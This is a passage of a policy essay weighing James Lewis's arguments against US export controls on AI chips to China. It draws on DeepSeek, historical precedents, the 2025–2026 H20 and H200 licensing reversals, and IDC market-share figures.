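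In July 2025, Lewis took part in a panel on these proposals organised by ITIF and the Center for European Policy Analysis. In their summary, on the page for ITIF's *Geofencing AI Chips* (2025), the organisers warned that location mandates could push customers towards suppliers outside the United States. Lewis makes a similar general argument about export controls, but this wording is the organisers', and his written work on the chip controls does not cover location checks.

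### Whether AI chips decide military power

Lewis's second claim would matter even if every smuggler were caught. In his CSIS commentary he wrote that fears about China using advanced chips for AI reflect "a misunderstanding of artificial intelligence technology". He did not say there what the misunderstanding was. His white paper for CSIS gives a fuller argument, which is mostly about war:

1. The balance between the United States and China depends on the size and capability of their forces, and on their doctrine (their settled ideas about how to fight) and strategy.
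2. Technology gives an advantage only when doctrine and strategy make good use of it, so a single technology such as AI is unlikely to change the outcome.
3. China is large enough, and spends enough, to improve its forces whatever the West does.

He concludes that controls meant to choke China's military technology are unlikely to succeed.

The premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion. They show that chips alone don't give a military advantage, but BIS only needs to show that chips help, for example by speeding up planning or improving autonomous weapons. If good doctrine makes technology useful, a Chinese army with good doctrine would gain more from advanced chips. Lewis also writes that Cold War controls struggled to maintain a marginal advantage over a larger opponent, and NATO evidently thought that advantage was worth the effort.

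Lewis also does not explain how to keep chips from China's military while keeping commercial sales open. He calls it "foolhardy" to allow unrestricted technology transfer to military users in China, but he concedes that military-civil fusion complicates any attempt to manage transfers. If exporters cannot reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, selling chips to China means selling some to its armed forces.

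China's armed forces seem to want the chips. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, cites a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, though he argues that the controls do more harm than good. Most of the institutions that C4ADS found buying chips had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, but they bought only 56 chips between them. No realistic controls will reliably stop purchases that small, and a laboratory working on drone navigation or image recognition may not need many more.

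The military case for chip controls is therefore strongest for uses that need huge amounts of computing power, above all training and running the most capable general models. How much these models will matter in war depends partly on how capable they become. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, which cites Lewis on the history of export controls, makes the case for loosening the chip rules conditional on this. Lewis's view is easier to accept if AI is more like earlier military technologies. His point about doctrine would carry less weight if AI far beyond human ability is close, because even a short American lead might then be decisive.

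### DeepSeek and the value of computing power

Lewis is partly right that older chips can substitute for newer ones. A developer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that this also takes more power and larger data centres (FDD, 2025). Based on Epoch AI's averages for 2026, matching 100,000 Nvidia chips would take about 650,000 Huawei chips, over 40 per cent of Huawei's output for the year. That figure excludes any performance lost in connecting so many chips together.

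The best-known evidence for Lewis's view comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections than the ones Washington had barred, and got more out of it by improving how the chips exchanged data. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits the company's progress to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data, and notes that its model was far cheaper than American ones.

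DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it seems. Like the A800, the H800 was a leading Nvidia chip, not an old one, and Nvidia had adapted both to comply with the 2022 rule. R1 therefore shows what good engineers can do with only slightly restricted chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described the chip controls as his company's biggest constraint, according to CNAS. David Feith, a former American official, testified in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also named limited access to advanced chips as the main obstacle to their AI plans. Both accounts come from supporters of the controls, but the executives had little reason to make American policy look effective.

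Results in 2026 are harder to interpret. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, although the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. That seems to support Lewis, since a large advantage in chips has produced a fairly small lead. But computing power also limits how many customers a company can serve. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices in China probably explain part of the gap.

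Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the comparison further. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". If distillation explains much of why the gap between Chinese and American models is small, that gap is poor evidence that China can do without advanced chips, because its developers would have relied on models trained with American computing power.

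## Whether chip bans speed up China's own industry

Lewis's main argument for selling chips to China is commercial. He thinks that a ban gives China's chipmakers customers they could not otherwise win, and that American firms may never get those customers back.

### The substitution argument

In his CSIS commentary Lewis argues roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies would rather buy American chips, because Chinese ones are not as good.
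2. A ban takes the American chips away.
3. Chinese chips are "good enough", so companies buy those instead of going without.
4. China's industry grows faster as a result, helped by subsidies and espionage.
5. American firms lose market share, often permanently.

Lewis concludes that the United States should sell China chips "but not their production technology". His argument implies but does not state that the money Chinese companies once spent on American chips now pays for research and new production at home.

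The argument depends heavily on the third step. A ban on chipmaking machines also sends Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers, and China's toolmakers have gained market share. Lewis does not explain why switching to domestic suppliers would defeat a ban on chips but not a ban on machines. The most likely explanation is that some Chinese chips are good enough for some uses, while no Chinese machine is yet good enough to make advanced chips.

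Huawei can sell only as many AI chips as Chinese factories can make, plus whatever it obtains from abroad. As long as equipment controls hold down Chinese production, a chip ban gives Huawei more willing customers than it can supply. The equipment controls, which Lewis prefers, therefore weaken his case against the chip ban.

### His five precedents

Lewis draws on four earlier American controls in the commentary and adds drones in his white paper.

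Lewis gives machine tools as an example. He writes that after the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine supplied Soviet submarine builders, the United States restricted its own toolmakers so tightly that most of them went out of business. But the sale became public only in 1987, and Japan had overtaken the United States as the largest producer of machine tools in 1982. By the end of 1986, American toolmakers had lost so much business at home that the Reagan administration persuaded Japan and Taiwan to limit their exports to the United States. Export controls may have made the decline worse, but they did not start it, and they cannot explain why American factories were buying Japanese machines.

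Satellites are a better example of the substitution Lewis describes. American companies had used Chinese rockets to launch satellites, and investigators found that some had helped Chinese engineers work out why launches failed. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same strict rules as weapons. European manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to looser controls.

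Even so, the controls do not account for all the lost sales, because orders for communications satellites also fell when the telecoms boom ended around 2000. The American industry as a whole suffered no permanent harm, even if small suppliers left the business, as Lewis says. His claim that China now launches more satellites than the United States was wrong by 2023, when SpaceX alone was launching many times more than China.

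The other three cases are harder to apply to AI chips:

- **Encryption software.** Lewis says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington lifted its restrictions in 1999. But a competitor needs only programmers to write encryption software, whereas an AI chip needs a fab.
- **Processors in the early 2000s.** Lewis says American limits inspired China to try harder to build a chip industry. He also says the limits failed to keep the processors out, so Chinese buyers had little need to switch. China already had state chip projects in the 1990s.
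- **Drones.** The United States refused to sell Turkey armed drones, and Turkey developed the Bayraktar. Its maker could buy cameras and engines from other Western countries, which is much easier than finding another source of advanced lithography machines.

The precedents support a narrower claim than the one Lewis makes. Controls cost American firms business when a capable competitor can get everything it needs to replace them. European satellite makers could get everything they needed, but Huawei so far can get only part of what it needs.

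### Whether China would have done it anyway

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the bans. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, dates the Chinese leadership's worry about dependence on foreign chips to more than a decade ago. It describes Beijing's strategy as buying American chips while building up Chinese companies meant to replace the American suppliers. If so, selling China more chips would not slow its effort to build its own industry.

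Lewis once thought much the same. In his 2021 comment to the Commerce Department, published by CSIS, he wrote that the American decision on chip sales was irrelevant to China's spending on its own industry. "Continued sales will not disincentivize China," he added. He also warned that failing to impose export restrictions would damage the American chip industry in the long run, although he expected the restrictions to affect equipment more than chips. The white paper, written two years later, still assumes that China will make progress whatever the West does.

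These statements are partly compatible with his later argument if the Chinese government and Chinese companies are considered separately. Before the controls, Beijing subsidised domestic chipmakers but let its internet companies buy what they liked. They mostly bought Nvidia chips, as Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, recalled in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). American sales may therefore have kept customers away from Huawei without changing the government's aims. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) takes this view, calling Beijing "hellbent" on self-reliance and saying American controls help that effort by forcing Chinese companies to work with domestic suppliers.

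Lewis does not draw that distinction, and it does not fully resolve the conflict. He wrote that chip restrictions accelerated China's efforts "through subsidies and espionage", and both are largely the work of the state. If the state had already made up its mind in 2021, the bans should not have changed its behaviour much. Lewis may have changed his mind after seeing how China responded.

In his 2021 comment, Lewis also made a simpler argument for selling less advanced chips, which was that American companies should earn money from them for as long as they could. That argument still works if China's plans are fixed, because the United States at least gets the revenue.

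### What happened when Washington lifted the bans

In 2025 the US government began to allow some of the chip sales it had blocked. If the bans were the only reason Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips, sales should have recovered.

The first case was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. It earned Nvidia $12–15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The Commerce Department blocked it in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department promised licences after all. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

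In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which is much more capable than the H20 but older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026. Tech Policy Press lists the conditions: testing in the United States, a cap on shipments to China at half of Nvidia's domestic sales, and a 25 per cent tariff. To collect the tariff, the government had Nvidia route the chips, which are made in Taiwan, through the United States.

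Beijing again restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In January Chinese customs officials said that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, according to the trade lawyer Thomas Howell in CSIS's *Export Controls*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August China was granting import licences case by case, but companies had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

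By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, too few to account for most of the stockpile in Hong Kong.

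Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent alone had approval for 150,000. The American licences had made little difference, because the main obstacle to H200 sales in 2026 was the Chinese government.

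Chinese companies still wanted the chips. According to the Hong Kong report, by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. This counts against the third step of Lewis's argument, because companies would not pay triple for an ageing American chip if Chinese ones were good enough for everything. Beijing also seems to see a difference between the chips. Officials reportedly planned to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference, the everyday running of finished models.

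### Nvidia's loss and Huawei's gain

Sales figures show a large shift towards Chinese suppliers. The table gives estimates from the research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's figure for 2025 is calculated from the 44 per cent fall that IDC found.

| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
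|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.2 million | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 | 28% |

Huawei's gain offset only about half of Nvidia's loss by number of chips, and less by computing power if the lost Nvidia chips were better. Other Chinese suppliers filled part of the gap. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now make up more than half the market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

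The Brookings commentary exaggerates when it puts the American share at "exactly zero". Few H200s had reached China by June, so most of the Nvidia chips IDC counted were probably weaker models.

Brookings gives two explanations for Beijing's refusal, and only the first suggests that the bans caused the shift. The first is that Chinese officials learned from the H20 episode that Washington could withdraw a chip at any time, so companies should not base their plans on American supply. That supports Lewis, especially his claim that lost customers do not come back. The second is that Beijing often shuts out foreign firms while a domestic competitor grows. No American ban provoked it to keep Visa and Mastercard out of domestic card payments while China UnionPay built its network, and Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024.

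Beijing might therefore have turned against Nvidia even without the bans, once Huawei had chips to sell. But it had tolerated Nvidia's dominance until Washington intervened, and the bans gave it a reason to stop and a group of customers already used to Huawei's chips. Most plausibly, the bans brought the change forward by some years. The number of years can't be determined from the reversals, because Washington lifted the bans only after Chinese companies had spent years preparing to do without American chips.

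The harm to American industry is also smaller so far than Lewis's precedents suggest. The toolmakers and satellite suppliers he cites lost exports and had nowhere else to sell. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, and Kress expects demand for its newer chips to make up for lost sales to China. Nvidia may have to rely on that demand more in future, because on 16 November 2026 the United States issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some data centres in Southeast Asia may turn to other suppliers, and Lewis's argument would then apply beyond China, though Huawei has few chips to spare for them.

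### Lewis's alternative

In a 2023 white paper for CSIS, Lewis proposes punishing China for how it acquires technology instead of trying to withhold the technology. Western countries would refuse to buy products that rest on stolen designs, illicit subsidies or know-how extracted from foreign firms as a condition of entering China. They would make the same demands of Beijing at every meeting and put their own innovation ahead of restricting China's.

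For the trade measures, Lewis would use existing laws, such as the national security exception in World Trade Organization rules and Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair practices. His example is China's new commercial airliner. Foreign manufacturers had to build aircraft in China to sell there, and Chinese companies learned from them. Lewis thinks the only effective answer is to restrict the airliner's exports.

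Lewis's model for diplomacy is a 1990s campaign to stop China selling missiles, in which Western officials raised the subject at every opportunity for several years. He admits that China is now more powerful and has more to lose from giving way. He also notes that China promised Washington in 2015 that it would stop commercial spying, but kept the promise for only a few months.

Theft would be very hard to prove. Lewis wants a lower standard of evidence than trade cases normally require, since Chinese companies could delay a strict process for years. He suggests tracking things governments can count, such as hacking incidents, arrests of spies and subsidies. But an increase in hacking does not show that a particular product contains stolen technology, and much of the best evidence is in intelligence files that agencies may not want to publish. A loose standard would also make it easier for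 governments to protect their own manufacturers by accusing Chinese ones of theft.

Lewis accepts that China would probably retaliate and calls this "the cost of confrontation". Retaliation could do serious harm. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and Washington soon went back to negotiating. Joint action by the allies would spread the risk, but each ally would also have a reason to let the others act first.

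Closing Western markets to Chinese products would have the least effect on AI chips, where Lewis wants to drop controls. Huawei sells its AI chips mainly in China, so it would lose little revenue. Chinese exporters of phones, cars and telecoms equipment have much more to lose.

The Japan External Trade Organization's support for the paper matters somewhat, because Japanese companies sell heavily to China and compete with Chinese exporters elsewhere. Fewer export bans and more barriers to Chinese goods would suit many of them. There is no sign that the funding changed Lewis's conclusions about chips, which also appear in the CSIS commentary.

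### What he has said since

Lewis's listed work for CSIS since mid-2025 is mostly about cyber defence. In May 2026 he was due to speak at an online CSIS event, *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026), about technology competition after the Trump–Xi summit. The announcement mentions innovation, cybersecurity and limits on AI but not chip sales, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the H200 licences.

He was clearer in July 2025, when he welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in CSIS's *Experts React* (2025). He wrote that export controls "won't preserve the U.S. lead" and that American companies should win the growing world market for AI before Chinese competitors do. He also approved of "reasonable restraints on chip manufacturing", which matches his earlier distinction between chips and the means of making them. The plan did not make that distinction. As Feith told Congress, it called for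 stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and for denying advanced AI computing power to foreign adversaries. Lewis praised the plan without mentioning the second recommendation, which he had argued against for two years.
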